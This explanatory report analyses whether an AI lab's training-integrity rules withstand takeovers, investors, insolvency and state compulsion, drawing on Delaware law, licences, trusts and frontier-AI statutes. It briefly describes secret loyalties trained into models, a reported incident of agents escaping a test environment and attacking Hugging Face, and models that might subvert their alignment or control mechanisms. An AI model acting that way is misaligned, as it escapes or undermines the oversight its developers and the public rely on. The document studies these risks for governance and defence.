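# Whether an AI lab's own training rules can survive acquisition, insolvency, investor pressure and government compulsion

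## What a private training rule is and what can override it

A training-integrity rule sets out who may change an artificial intelligence (AI) model's goals or loyalties in training, and what approval and records the change requires. The rule is private when the company developing the model adopts it voluntarily, without a statute requiring it. The company can also entrench the rule by making it harder to change than an ordinary company decision, so that executives cannot repeal it alone.

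Entrenching a rule restrains insiders, but pressure can also come from outside the company. A buyer may take it over, investors may make their money conditional on a change, it may become insolvent, or a state may order it to do what the rule forbids. Whether the rule survives depends mostly on corporate, bankruptcy and national security law, which for most of the companies concerned means the law of the United States and of Delaware, where they are incorporated. The fullest test so far is the 2026 dispute between the US government and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

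### How training sets a model's goals

A language model consists of model weights, which are many billions of learned numbers, and anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can train the model further. In pre-training, a program has the model predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection and adjusts the weights after each error. In post-training, the developer uses smaller sets of sample answers, and scores for good and bad conduct, to set how the model behaves, including what it refuses, what it works towards in a long task, and whose instructions it follows when two people's instructions conflict. "Goals" and "loyalties" are shorthand for these tendencies, and nothing below depends on whether a model wants anything.

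*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) contrasts AI models, which learn their behaviour from patterns in data, with ordinary software, in which developers write explicit instructions. The finished model file has no line that reads "obey the operator before the user", so a reviewer cannot check such a line to see whether someone has altered it.

Loyalty may also need to be trained separately from capability. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes models trained to protect the interests of the person they represent against an opponent, and reports that training for capability alone did not produce that loyalty. It explains that a loyal model has to judge whom it represents, who may see which information and whose interests to preserve, and that capability training gives it no practice in making those judgments. The setting is narrow, since much of the measurement concerns what an agent leaks to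 the other side. If the result carries over to other settings, though, a developer has to train for loyalty deliberately, and somebody in the company chooses whom the model will be loyal to.

The reward for tampering with that choice grows with the number of people who rely on the model. Banerjee and Aarne cite an Ernst & Young figure that 64% of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week. Someone who could bias the model these employees consult would gain influence over many decisions at once, but would probably lose it if anyone noticed. In Banerjee and Aarne's account, the most serious form of tampering is a secret loyalty, where a model schemes to benefit one party across many kinds of situations without needing a trigger. They judged that models at the time lacked the situational awareness and agency to do this, but that later models might soon have both.

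They rank foreign states as the most likely attackers and company insiders as moderately likely. Among insiders, they single out executives, who can often override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need, and may influence the internal review meant to catch them. They also worry about junior engineers, who work directly with the training systems and attract less attention. But a rule aimed only at junior engineers would miss the executives, who are best placed to get round it.

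Banerjee and Aarne give the usual definition of AI integrity, which is freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications". A new owner who retrains the model openly and through the proper channels doesn't violate integrity in this sense, because the owner has authorized the change. So a training-integrity rule has to settle who can authorize changes to the model, and also who can change who has that authority.

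### The example rule

Such a rule could directly adopt some of the controls that Banerjee and Aarne recommend. Multi-party authorization prevents any one person from acting alone. Tamper-proof logs record who approved a model, what tests it went through and how it should behave. With signed checkpoints, the developer saves a snapshot of the weights, computes a short fingerprint of it (a hash) and signs the record, so that anyone with access can later check whether the model in service is the one the reviewers approved. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, an older post, describes requiring a second person as already widespread at major technology companies. Under this practice, nobody has standing access to critical systems, and anyone who needs access must ask a coworker for it, for a limited time and with a business reason.

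Put together with a lock on amendments, these controls give the following rule:

> Two people who are independent of each other must sign off on any training run that changes a model's goals or changes whose orders it follows. An auditor outside the company holds the log of these runs. Nobody may amend this rule without the consent of a trust.

The trust is a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The rule is hypothetical, and every later section tests it.

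The rule has weak points even without outside pressure. Almost every post-training run shifts a model's conduct a little, so the rule's scope depends heavily on what counts as changing the model's goals. A narrow definition lets an executive skip the signatures by labelling a run a capability update, while a broad one requires two people to sign for many routine experiments. Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of their security measures slow the work enough to deter companies from using them. The rule also covers only training, so it misses standing instructions, which can redirect a model in use without a training run.

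The log also has limits. A signature proves that somebody approved a run, but not that the run matched its description. An auditor can fairly easily check a finished model against its fingerprint, but the weights change constantly during training, so there is no fixed fingerprint to compare them with. The auditor also can't check the run by repeating it, because training does not produce exactly the same result twice. Banerjee and Aarne would like developers to store a snapshot at each training step, but admit that this would probably require too much storage. An auditor under the example rule would therefore have good evidence about saved versions of the model and weaker evidence about what happened between them.

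Parts of such a rule already exist in published documents. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as of October 19, 2026, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 1, 2027, partly to ensure that insiders, attackers or the models themselves have not manipulated training. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, also makes an industry-wide recommendation that, once AI can automate AI research, companies have controls strong enough to stop any employee, including the chief executive, from getting round their internal usage rules. Anthropic does not commit to following that recommendation unilaterally.

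The roadmap also reports that Anthropic has stopped routinely checking samples of its post-training data against Claude's constitution, the public document that sets out how the model should behave. It stopped because the checks caught nothing that existing reviews had missed. That may be a good reason, but the roadmap is a set of goals that the company says it can change, and the arrangement did not require an outside trust's consent.

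### Where in a company a rule can sit

How hard a rule is to repeal depends less on its wording than on the document that contains it.

Company policy is the lowest layer. Management writes it and can rewrite it, unless the board of directors has reserved the subject for itself. A board resolution is one level higher, because executives cannot undo it, though a later majority of the directors can. Anthropic's scaling policy works at about this level. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of Anthropic's directors. Since the trustees' consent is not required, the board could approve a change over their objection, leaving them only their power over board seats. The policy's change log lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026,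 five of them from 2026. Anthropic says that it always meant the policy to be a living document. That flexibility has some merit for a technical rule, but it makes the policy a poor place for a promise that is supposed to outlast the people who wrote it.

Bylaws are the company's standing rules on meetings, officers and board procedure. In Delaware the stockholders can amend them, and so can the directors if the charter allows it, as charters commonly do. When the directors have that power, a training rule in the bylaws is barely safer than one in a board resolution, because they can change either.

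The charter, or certificate of incorporation, ranks above all of these. The board must propose any amendment, and the holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must approve it. The charter can require a larger vote, and removing that requirement then takes the same larger vote.

A charter can also create a special share, which is a separate class of stock with its own powers. The class votes separately on any amendment that would harm its special rights, so a trust that holds all of the class can veto such an amendment, unless the drafters include a way around the veto. Anthropic's trust holds such a class. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the arrangement as Anthropic's outside counsel, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that a supermajority of stockholders can change the trust's rights without the trustees' agreement. They call this a failsafe that protects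 stockholders.

The first two parts of the example rule, on signatures and the log, could sit in any of these layers. The requirement of a trust's consent has to be in the charter to bind the board, preferably backed by a special share, because the board could delete it from a policy. A company would probably not put its training procedures in its charter, since a charter is a public filing and slow to amend. It could instead add a short charter clause that forbids changes to a named policy unless the trust agrees.

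### What public benefit status adds

Since August 2013, a Delaware business has been able to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter states a public purpose. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

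The duty to balance is real but hard to enforce. Under the statute, directors do not owe it to the people affected or to anyone with an interest in the public benefit. Only stockholders can sue to enforce it, and the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less. At an AI company worth $100 billion, the plaintiffs would need $2 billion of stock before a listing but only $2 million after it. In the 2019 code, the minimum applied to derivative suits, which stockholders bring on the company's behalf. It now applies to any suit to enforce the duty.

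A plaintiff who gets that far faces a standard that is lenient to directors. A director's decision passes if it is informed, disinterested and not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Anthropic made much the same point when it announced its trust, saying that public benefit status permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. For the example rule, that status helps directors who want to keep a costly safeguard, but it gives almost no one a way to force reluctant directors to keep it.

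Public benefit corporation status has also become easier to drop. Delaware used to require the approval of two-thirds of the outstanding stock before such a company could remove its public purpose or merge into a company without one. Since a 2020 change, the ordinary rule has applied, and a majority of the outstanding stock is enough. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) had a section on the votes required for "certain amendments and mergers", but in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2020), the section with that number deals only with nonprofit companies that have no stock. Shareholders now need half the votes to block the change, up from slightly more than a third. A company that wants the old protection can write the two-thirds vote into its charter.

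### Four ways a rule can fail

A rule can stop protecting a model without anyone breaking it in secret.

The simplest way to override a private training rule is to repeal it. If the people with power to amend the example rule repealed it, a training run that had needed two signatures would need none. The trust can veto a repeal, but its veto is only as strong as the layer that contains it.

Replacement means changing the people who apply a rule without changing its text. A rule relies on signatories, an auditor, trustees and directors, and somebody appoints each of them. Two employees who owe their jobs to the same new owner can supply two signatures. The example rule requires signatories to be independent but doesn't specify who judges whether they are.

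A private training rule binds the company that adopted it, but the model's weights are a file that can move to another company. A firm that acquires the weights or a copy of them never adopted the rule, so it may train the model as it likes unless a contract or law restricts it.

Displacement happens when a higher legal duty applies. A valid statute, court order or government order with proper legal authority outranks anything a company writes for itself, including its charter. The company must then do what its own rule forbids, even if the trustees and the servers holding the weights have not changed. Signatures and logs are of little use in any of the four cases, because they exist to catch changes that someone wants to hide.

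A change of control usually overrides a training rule by putting new people in charge of it, though a buyer can also take the technology and leave behind the company that the rule binds. Investors who control funding can press the lab to repeal the rule or to appoint directors who will vote for repeal. In insolvency, control can pass to new people, who can then sell the model weights to a buyer the rule never bound. A state can override the rule with a legal order, or seize the weights without changing the rule.

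## Whom each kind of rule binds: promises, property, trusts, statutes and technical controls

The layer of a company's documents that holds a rule decides how easily insiders can repeal it. Against a buyer, a creditor or a government, the rule's legal form matters more, because it determines who may object and what a court can give them. Five questions bring out the differences:

- Whom does the rule bind?
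- Who can enforce it?
- Can a court order the company to follow the rule, or only to pay for breaking it?
- If someone else obtains the model weights, does the duty go with them?
- Does the rule give way to a valid government order?

In outline, the main legal forms compare like this:

| Form | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it | Remedy | Does it follow the weights? | Does it yield to a valid federal order? |
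|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | The company, until it changes the policy | Nobody directly; regulators, if the policy misleads the public | Penalties or an injunction for deception | No | Yes |
| Contract | The parties | The parties | Usually money, sometimes performance | Only if the new holder takes on the contract | Yes |
| Intellectual-property licence | Anyone who needs the owner's permission | The owner of the rights | An injunction or money | Largely | Yes, usually with compensation |
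| Trust or charitable restriction | Trustees, or a nonprofit's directors | An attorney general, or an enforcer whom the trust names | Usually performance | Only if the trust owns the weights | Yes |
| State statute | Developers above a set size | The state's attorney general | Mostly civil penalties | A large new developer has its own duties | Yes |

A valid federal order prevails over all these kinds of rule, so a lab that wants to keep its own rule has to show that the order is invalid. The other four answers vary a good deal.

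### A published policy

A company that publishes a policy on its own initiative has usually not made a promise that a court would enforce. Contract law generally enforces a promise only if the other party gave something in exchange or reasonably relied on it to their detriment, and someone who only read a safety policy on a website has done neither.

Anthropic's pledge to pause training was a promise of this kind. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, implicitly required a pause if the company's models became more powerful than its safeguards could handle. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026, points out that Anthropic reserved a right in the same document to revise the commitments if other developers declined to match them. On February 24, 2026, version 3.0 replaced the pause with a roadmap of non-binding goals, regular risk reports and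 recommendations for the whole industry.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". According to the essay, the research organisation GovAI largely agreed, on the grounds that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard and that an honest policy is better than a commitment nobody will keep. The essay's objection is that the pledge disappeared just as keeping it became expensive. Anthropic raised $30 billion that month at a valuation of $380 billion. The timing is suggestive but doesn't show that any investor asked for the change.

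Whatever the reason, nobody outside the company had a right to stop it. Later versions gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust some new powers. Under version 3.2, the trustees can demand an outside review of the risk reports, and the reviewers need their approval. But those powers are in the same policy, so the board can take them away.

A policy can still create liability while it stands, because consumer-protection law forbids businesses from misleading the public about what they do. California relied on this in November 2026, when it sued OpenAI over a July incident in which agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict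 control and constant oversight, but that it had missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has identified.

California is seeking an injunction, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court had ruled on the claims when the article appeared. A win for California would give labs a stronger reason to describe their training controls accurately. It would do little to make them keep those controls, because a lab could drop the two-signature requirement without deceiving anyone if it announced the change openly.

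### A contract with an outsider

A contract gives at least one outsider the right to sue if the lab breaks it. If the lab promises an auditor a copy of every entry in its training log, the auditor can sue if the lab stops sending them. Other people generally can't sue unless the contract was meant to benefit them, so a lab that wants its trust to be able to sue should make the trust a party or name it as a beneficiary.

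The usual remedy is damages, which aim to put the injured side where it would have been if the other had kept its promise. Damages are often close to worthless for enforcing a training rule. If a lab changes a model's loyalties without telling its auditor, the public may suffer a great deal, but the auditor loses little more than its fee, and some auditors don't charge one. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research lab has agreed to assess OpenAI's alignment tests without payment. If OpenAI broke that agreement, it would be hard to put a figure on Transluce's loss.

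Courts refuse to enforce an agreed sum that is out of proportion to the likely loss and works as a penalty, so the parties can't solve this by naming an enormous figure in the contract. A customer may be better placed than an auditor. For example, a bank that has built its services on a model can show real losses if the model's goals change, and it can reserve a right to cancel and switch suppliers.

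The alternative is specific performance, where a court orders the company to do what it promised. Courts grant it when money would be an inadequate remedy, and in Delaware it helps if the contract states that a breach would cause irreparable harm. Courts are more willing to order a definite act than a working relationship they would have to supervise for years. They are therefore more likely to enforce "send the auditor a copy of each log entry" or "start no such run without two signatures" than "cooperate with the auditor".

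A contract can give less than the promise that preceded it, as OpenAI's recent agreements with outside assessors show. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's systems, but nobody could sue to enforce that pledge. On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. AI safety researchers told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that these fell well short of the pledge.

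The access is still useful for checking a training rule. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, lists saved versions of models, source code, and training and evaluation data among the materials assessors may receive, depending on the assessment. But OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests during its six weeks. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends, can request redactions of non-public information, and has barred Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

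Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms on what Apollo may publish. If an engineer told Apollo's team that somebody had changed a model's loyalties, Apollo couldn't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. Apollo could still report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how that limited its conclusions. OpenAI says no standard yet exists for such assessments and that it expects to deepen them.

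The example rule is stronger here because the auditor already holds the log and doesn't have to ask for the entries, though a confidentiality clause could still keep the auditor from telling anyone about them.

When a buyer acquires the lab's shares, the lab remains a party to its contracts. A buyer that acquires only the weights generally isn't bound by those contracts unless it agrees to be. An insolvent lab may be able to reject a contract and leave the other party, such as an auditor, with a claim for damages. A valid government order normally excuses a party that it prevents from performing.

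### A restriction attached to the weights

It would be more convenient if the rule bound whoever later acquired the model. Land law allows something close to this. A landowner can promise a neighbour never to build above two storeys, and if the promise meets certain conditions, it binds everyone who later buys the land.

Courts have long resisted enforcing such restrictions against later buyers of movable goods. A buyer of land can find a restriction in a public register, but most goods have no register and change hands often, so a buyer would have to investigate the history of every object. A seller who could attach any condition would also keep controlling things it no longer owned, and could use the conditions to suppress competition.

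The US Supreme Court applied this thinking to patented goods in *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017). Lexmark sold toner cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed not to reuse or resell them. Other companies obtained the empty cartridges, refilled them and sold them. The Court held that Lexmark's patent rights in a cartridge ended when it sold the cartridge, so it could not sue the refillers for infringement, even though they knew of the restriction. At most it could sue its own customers for breach of contract.

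By analogy, a lab that sold its weights outright with a notice reading "no retraining without two signatures" would have a contract claim against the first buyer but probably no property claim against later buyers. It might be able to sue a later buyer who knowingly induced the first to break the contract.

An intellectual-property licence avoids much of this problem. The owner keeps the rights in the weights and permits others to use them on stated conditions. A company that retrains the model outside those conditions infringes the owner's rights as well as breaking a contract. The owner can also sue later holders, because they need permission too. Courts can stop infringement by injunction, though they don't grant one automatically.

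The wording of a licence term affects whether breaking it can infringe copyright. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that the terms of a free software licence were conditions of the permission to copy, so ignoring them could infringe copyright. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), another appeals court treated a ban on automated play in an online game as only a promise, because breaking it did not involve an act that copyright reserves to the owner, such as copying or adapting. A condition on retraining should fit that test fairly well, since retraining a model copies and alters its weights.

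This assumes that copyright covers weights. That is uncertain in the United States, because copyright there requires a human author and a training program sets the numbers. Trade-secret law is the more dependable basis. It can bind someone who acquires the weights knowing that they came through a breach of confidence, but it offers little protection once the weights are public.

A licence also needs an owner who is separate from the user, so under the example rule the trust, or a company it controls, would have to own the weights. The lab would be giving away its most valuable asset, and investors and lenders would have reason to object. The rule would then depend on the owner, who can waive the conditions or sell the rights. If the federal government infringes a patent or copyright, the owner can generally claim compensation but can't get an injunction.

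### Trusts and charitable restrictions

A purpose trust, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, holds property for a stated purpose instead of for named people. The trustees must use the property for that purpose, and a court can order them to if someone with the right to enforce the trust asks. The state's attorney general usually has that right for a charitable trust, while for other purpose trusts it may belong to a person named in the trust document.

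Trust property is one of the few kinds of property that still carry a duty after a sale. If a trustee wrongly transfers it, a recipient who knew of the wrong generally has to give it back, although a buyer who paid in good faith may keep it. For an AI lab, this protection covers only what the trust holds. Anthropic's trust holds the company's special shares but not its model weights, so the weights are not protected in this way.

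The most developed example so far comes from charity law. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, and in October 2025 it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charitable assets in their states, agreed not to object in exchange for commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records them in 28 paragraphs, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists very similar terms.

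The agreement goes further on safety than the balancing duty that comes with public benefit status. OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The for-profit company also agreed to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security.

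The nonprofit keeps control through a special class of shares, Class N. The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change the mission, merge or sell material assets. These rights last as long as the nonprofit holds the Class N shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up.

The nonprofit must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or a material cut in the Class N rights. The notice doesn't count as filed until it includes all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal at the nonprofit's expense. He can't veto the proposal, but the notice period gives him time to go to court before the deal closes.

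It is unclear whether these terms would stop OpenAI from retraining a model to serve someone else's interests, because none of them specifies who may change a model's goals. The committee oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", which should include training, but its most specific power concerns releases and may not cover a model retrained only for internal use. The contract that could settle the matter is not public. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned over the restructuring, complains that OpenAI has not explained what it counts as a safety and security decision.

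Only the attorneys general can enforce the undertakings directly. The Delaware Department of Justice says that Kathy Jennings, the state's attorney general, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". The California agreement gives members of the public no right to sue. Disputes under it go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement sets no penalty, so the court would decide the remedy and could probably order OpenAI to comply. California's November 2026 suit is in the same court, but it alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, with no separate claim for breach of the agreement.

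The agreement is much harder to repeal than a policy because it can end only if both sides consent in writing. A vote of OpenAI's directors or stockholders isn't enough. But California's attorney general can agree to change it, and a successor to Rob Bonta, who made the agreement, may care less about it than he does. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, said in *Harvard Law* (Gioino, 2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it harder to sell shares to the public, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked for changes.

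Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally asked for delays to models twice and had caused other delays by requesting more data. Critics doubt that this amounts to independent control. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

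The overlap between the two boards partly supports that criticism. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' scorecard from October 2026, all but two of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose appointment in September met a deadline in the agreement. This overlap weakens the approval right, because most of the people who control it have to approve their own decisions. Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help it oversee the company.

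Someone who bought the weights with the nonprofit's consent would not be a party to the agreement. The agreement's protection comes before the sale, through the consent and the notice.

### State statutes

A statute binds companies whether or not they agree to it. California's frontier-AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it.

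SB 53 contains little about training itself. It requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer, including by insiders, and how its internal governance ensures that people follow the framework. The company decides how many people must approve a training run and who may change a model's goals. A new owner can authorize the modification, as under the usual definition of AI integrity.

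SB 53 does let the state enforce a company's published framework. If the company doesn't follow it, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a lab put the example rule into its framework, an unsigned training run could lead to a penalty. Private parties can't bring the case, and a penalty doesn't undo the run. The lab can also amend the framework, as long as it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days.

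Because the framework is enforceable, a company has a reason to put less in it. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI did this. OpenAI already had a Preparedness Framework, which deals with dangerous capabilities and applies to models in internal use. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. The coalition says the new document is narrower because it applies largely to models OpenAI deploys externally, omits the commitment to stop further development when a model reaches a critical level of capability, and says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input.

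The *OpenAI Report Card* notes that after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI urged California's governor to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits. A statutory duty to give an auditor the training log would be harder to escape than a contractual one, because it would also bind a buyer that kept developing frontier models.

New York and Illinois have also passed frontier-AI laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, like California's law, requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

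A buyer that develops frontier models on the same scale has to publish its own framework, but it doesn't have to copy the seller's. Valid federal law overrides state law, and SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A federal customer could therefore remove part of the state's protection by contract, without issuing an order.

### Obstacles that need no legal right

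Some safeguards work by making a change difficult or visible, whether or not the law allows it. They matter most when the person who wants the change has the legal right to make it.

A lab can encrypt its stored weights and divide the key among several holders. In a common arrangement, any three of five holders can rebuild the key, but two alone learn nothing about it. If the lab's employees hold only two of the five pieces, a new owner can't open the stored copy without help from at least one outsider. But computers generally have to decrypt the weights to run or train the model, so an owner who controls those machines may be able to copy the weights. Specialised hardware can make this harder, but the owner also controls that hardware. A court that recognises the new owner's title can also order the outside keyholders to cooperate.

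Staff can refuse to do the work, and they have defeated a legally valid decision before. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, reportedly in part over safety, nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reinstated him. Staff pressure therefore protects a training rule only if enough of the staff want the rule. Fried makes a related point to Gioino about what happened next, when the board members most concerned with safety lost their seats and several prominent safety researchers left. If the people most likely to object resign, a new owner is left with the staff who will do the work.

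The owner may also need fewer engineers than before. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* cites Anthropic's own figures that its Claude models write more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, and that a typical engineer ships about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The amount of code is a poor measure of what a training team does, but if the trend extends to post-training, a few willing engineers with an existing model could replace a team that had walked out.

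An outside log survives a change of ownership because the new owner can't delete entries that somebody else holds. The owner can stop sending new entries, but the auditor will notice the gap. This helps customers if the auditor is free to tell them, but the log gives the auditor no way to stop the training run.

A lab can also train the model to refuse certain tasks, or to keep to certain goals when later instructions conflict with them. This restrains people who can only give the model instructions. Someone who can train it further has much more power over it, and researchers have often weakened a model's refusals with fairly little extra training.

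Making the model resist retraining would give stronger protection, but it would be a worse idea. A model that resisted a malicious owner might also resist a developer correcting a mistake, since it would have to judge which of them it faced. Apollo Research will look for such resistance at OpenAI by investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms. A government might also treat trained-in limits as a reason to exclude the supplier altogether.

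An owner with the weights, enough of the staff and the computing power could get past all of these obstacles. It could write new sample answers, reward the conduct it wanted and test the model until the old goals no longer showed. If some of them persisted, it could go back to a snapshot from before post-training, when the model had most of its general knowledge but little of the conduct the lab later taught it. The owner would have to repeat the post-training and might lose some skills the model had gained there, but it wouldn't have to rebuild the model from scratch.

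## Mergers, takeovers and deals that take only the staff and technology

A change of control is any transaction that gives a new party the power to direct a company or its main assets. The buyer can purchase the company's shares, merge with it or buy its assets. Any of these can leave the same engineers training the same model for a new owner, but they differ in who must agree and what happens to the charter. The charter matters most for the example rule, because the lab would use it to require a trust's consent.

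### Buying shares, merging and buying assets

In a share purchase, the buyer buys directly from the stockholders. If the company is listed, the buyer usually makes a tender offer, which is a public offer to buy shares at a stated price. Each holder decides whether to sell, and there is no stockholder vote. The target's board can resist, for example with a poison pill, which lets the other holders buy new shares at a discount if a bidder's stake passes a set level.

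A share purchase leaves the company's charter, policies and contracts as they were. The example rule still binds the lab but not the buyer. The buyer's shares normally carry enough votes to replace the directors, and the new directors can repeal any rule that a board has the power to repeal. If the charter requires the trust's consent to repeal the example rule, the new directors need that consent, but they can still choose new people to sign for training runs.

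A merger combines two companies by law and binds even the stockholders who voted against it. In Delaware, the target's board must approve the merger agreement, and the holders of a majority of the target's outstanding voting stock must normally adopt it. The buyer's stockholders often get no vote, because the buyer sets up a subsidiary to merge with the target.

If the target merges into that subsidiary, the target and its charter both cease to exist. More often, the subsidiary merges into the target, which survives as a company the buyer wholly owns. The merger agreement then usually gives the target a short new charter. Either way, the target's old shares normally turn into cash or shares of the buyer, and a trust's special share can be converted too. The surviving company keeps the target's contracts, so an auditor with a contract could still demand its log entries. But the company would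 no longer need the trust's consent to drop the two signatures.

In an asset sale, the buyer acquires specific assets, such as the model weights, the training data and the computing contracts. The seller's board must approve the sale. If the sale covers all or substantially all of the company's assets, the holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must approve it too. Delaware courts look at how much of the company's value is being sold and how far the sale changes its business, so selling a lab's only important model would probably need a stockholder vote even though the model is a single file.

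The charter stays with the seller after an asset sale, so the example rule still binds the seller, which no longer has a model to train, but not the buyer. A bankruptcy sale can remove further restrictions.

### The merger trap

Delaware's amendment statute gives a class of stock a separate vote on charter amendments that would harm it. The merger statute gives no such vote, so a company that can't get a class's consent to an amendment may be able to reach the same result by merging.

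The leading case is *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft* (1989). Warner was merging with Time, and a subsidiary of Chris-Craft held Warner preferred stock. The stock's terms required Warner to get the consent of two-thirds of the holders before changing their rights for the worse. The merger would replace their shares with new preferred stock in Time. Chancellor William Allen ruled that the holders had no class vote even if the exchange hurt them, because the harm would come from the merger and not from an amendment. The drafters of the stock's terms had closely followed the amendment statute's wording and had not mentioned mergers. Delaware courts treat the merger and amendment statutes as independent, so a transaction that is valid under one doesn't have to satisfy the other.

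*Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998) had the opposite result because the charter expressly covered mergers. Avatex planned to merge into a shell company it had created, which would convert its preferred stock into common stock and eliminate the charter that protected the preferred stockholders. That charter required a two-thirds vote of the preferred stock for any harmful amendment or repeal of its terms, "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". The Delaware Supreme Court held that those words had to be given effect and that a merger that eliminated the charter repealed its terms, so the preferred stockholders were entitled to a vote.

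Courts read special stock rights narrowly, so a charter that doesn't mention mergers usually helps the company. In *Benchmark v. Vague* (2002), an investor failed to stop a merger that pushed its stock further down the order of payment, because its charter rights lacked the explicit reference to mergers found in *Avatex*.

The example rule would probably fall into this trap, since it only prohibits anyone from amending it without the trust's consent. A buyer could merge the lab into a shell whose charter had no such clause. A safer version would read:

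> Neither the company nor any successor may amend, repeal or avoid this rule, whether by merger, consolidation, conversion, transfer of assets or otherwise, without the consent of a trust.

A merger could still leave the rule and the trust's rights intact while giving the buyer all the other shares. The buyer could then start replacing the people who apply the rule, without amending or repealing anything. To prevent this, the trust would need a separate right to block any merger or other change of control.

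### Selling a company with a public purpose

Under *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), when the directors of an ordinary Delaware company sell control for cash, they must seek the best price reasonably available. They can't take a lower bid just because they prefer the bidder's plans for the public.

*eBay v. Newmark* (2010) shows how little discretion ordinary directors have. The two men who controlled Craigslist, a classified advertising site, had adopted a poison pill to protect its community-minded culture from eBay, a minority stockholder. The court struck down the pill, holding that the directors of a for-profit company could not use it to defend a purpose unconnected to stockholder value.

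The balancing duty gives the directors of a public benefit corporation more discretion. Suppose one bidder offers $100 billion and plans to scrap the example rule, while another offers $90 billion and promises to keep it. Directors of an ordinary company selling for cash would struggle to justify taking the lower offer. Directors of a public benefit corporation could probably take it, if they were informed and had no personal interest in the outcome. They could also take the higher offer, as long as they had weighed the other interests first.

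No Delaware court appears to have decided how *Revlon* applies to a contested sale of a public benefit corporation. A court might drop the duty to seek the best price, or it might keep examining closely how the directors ran the sale but let them consider more than price when choosing the buyer. Nobody knows how far below the highest bid a court would let them go. Someone would also need to enforce the buyer's promise after the sale. Stockholders who have taken cash and left have little reason to sue, so the trust should be a party to the promise.

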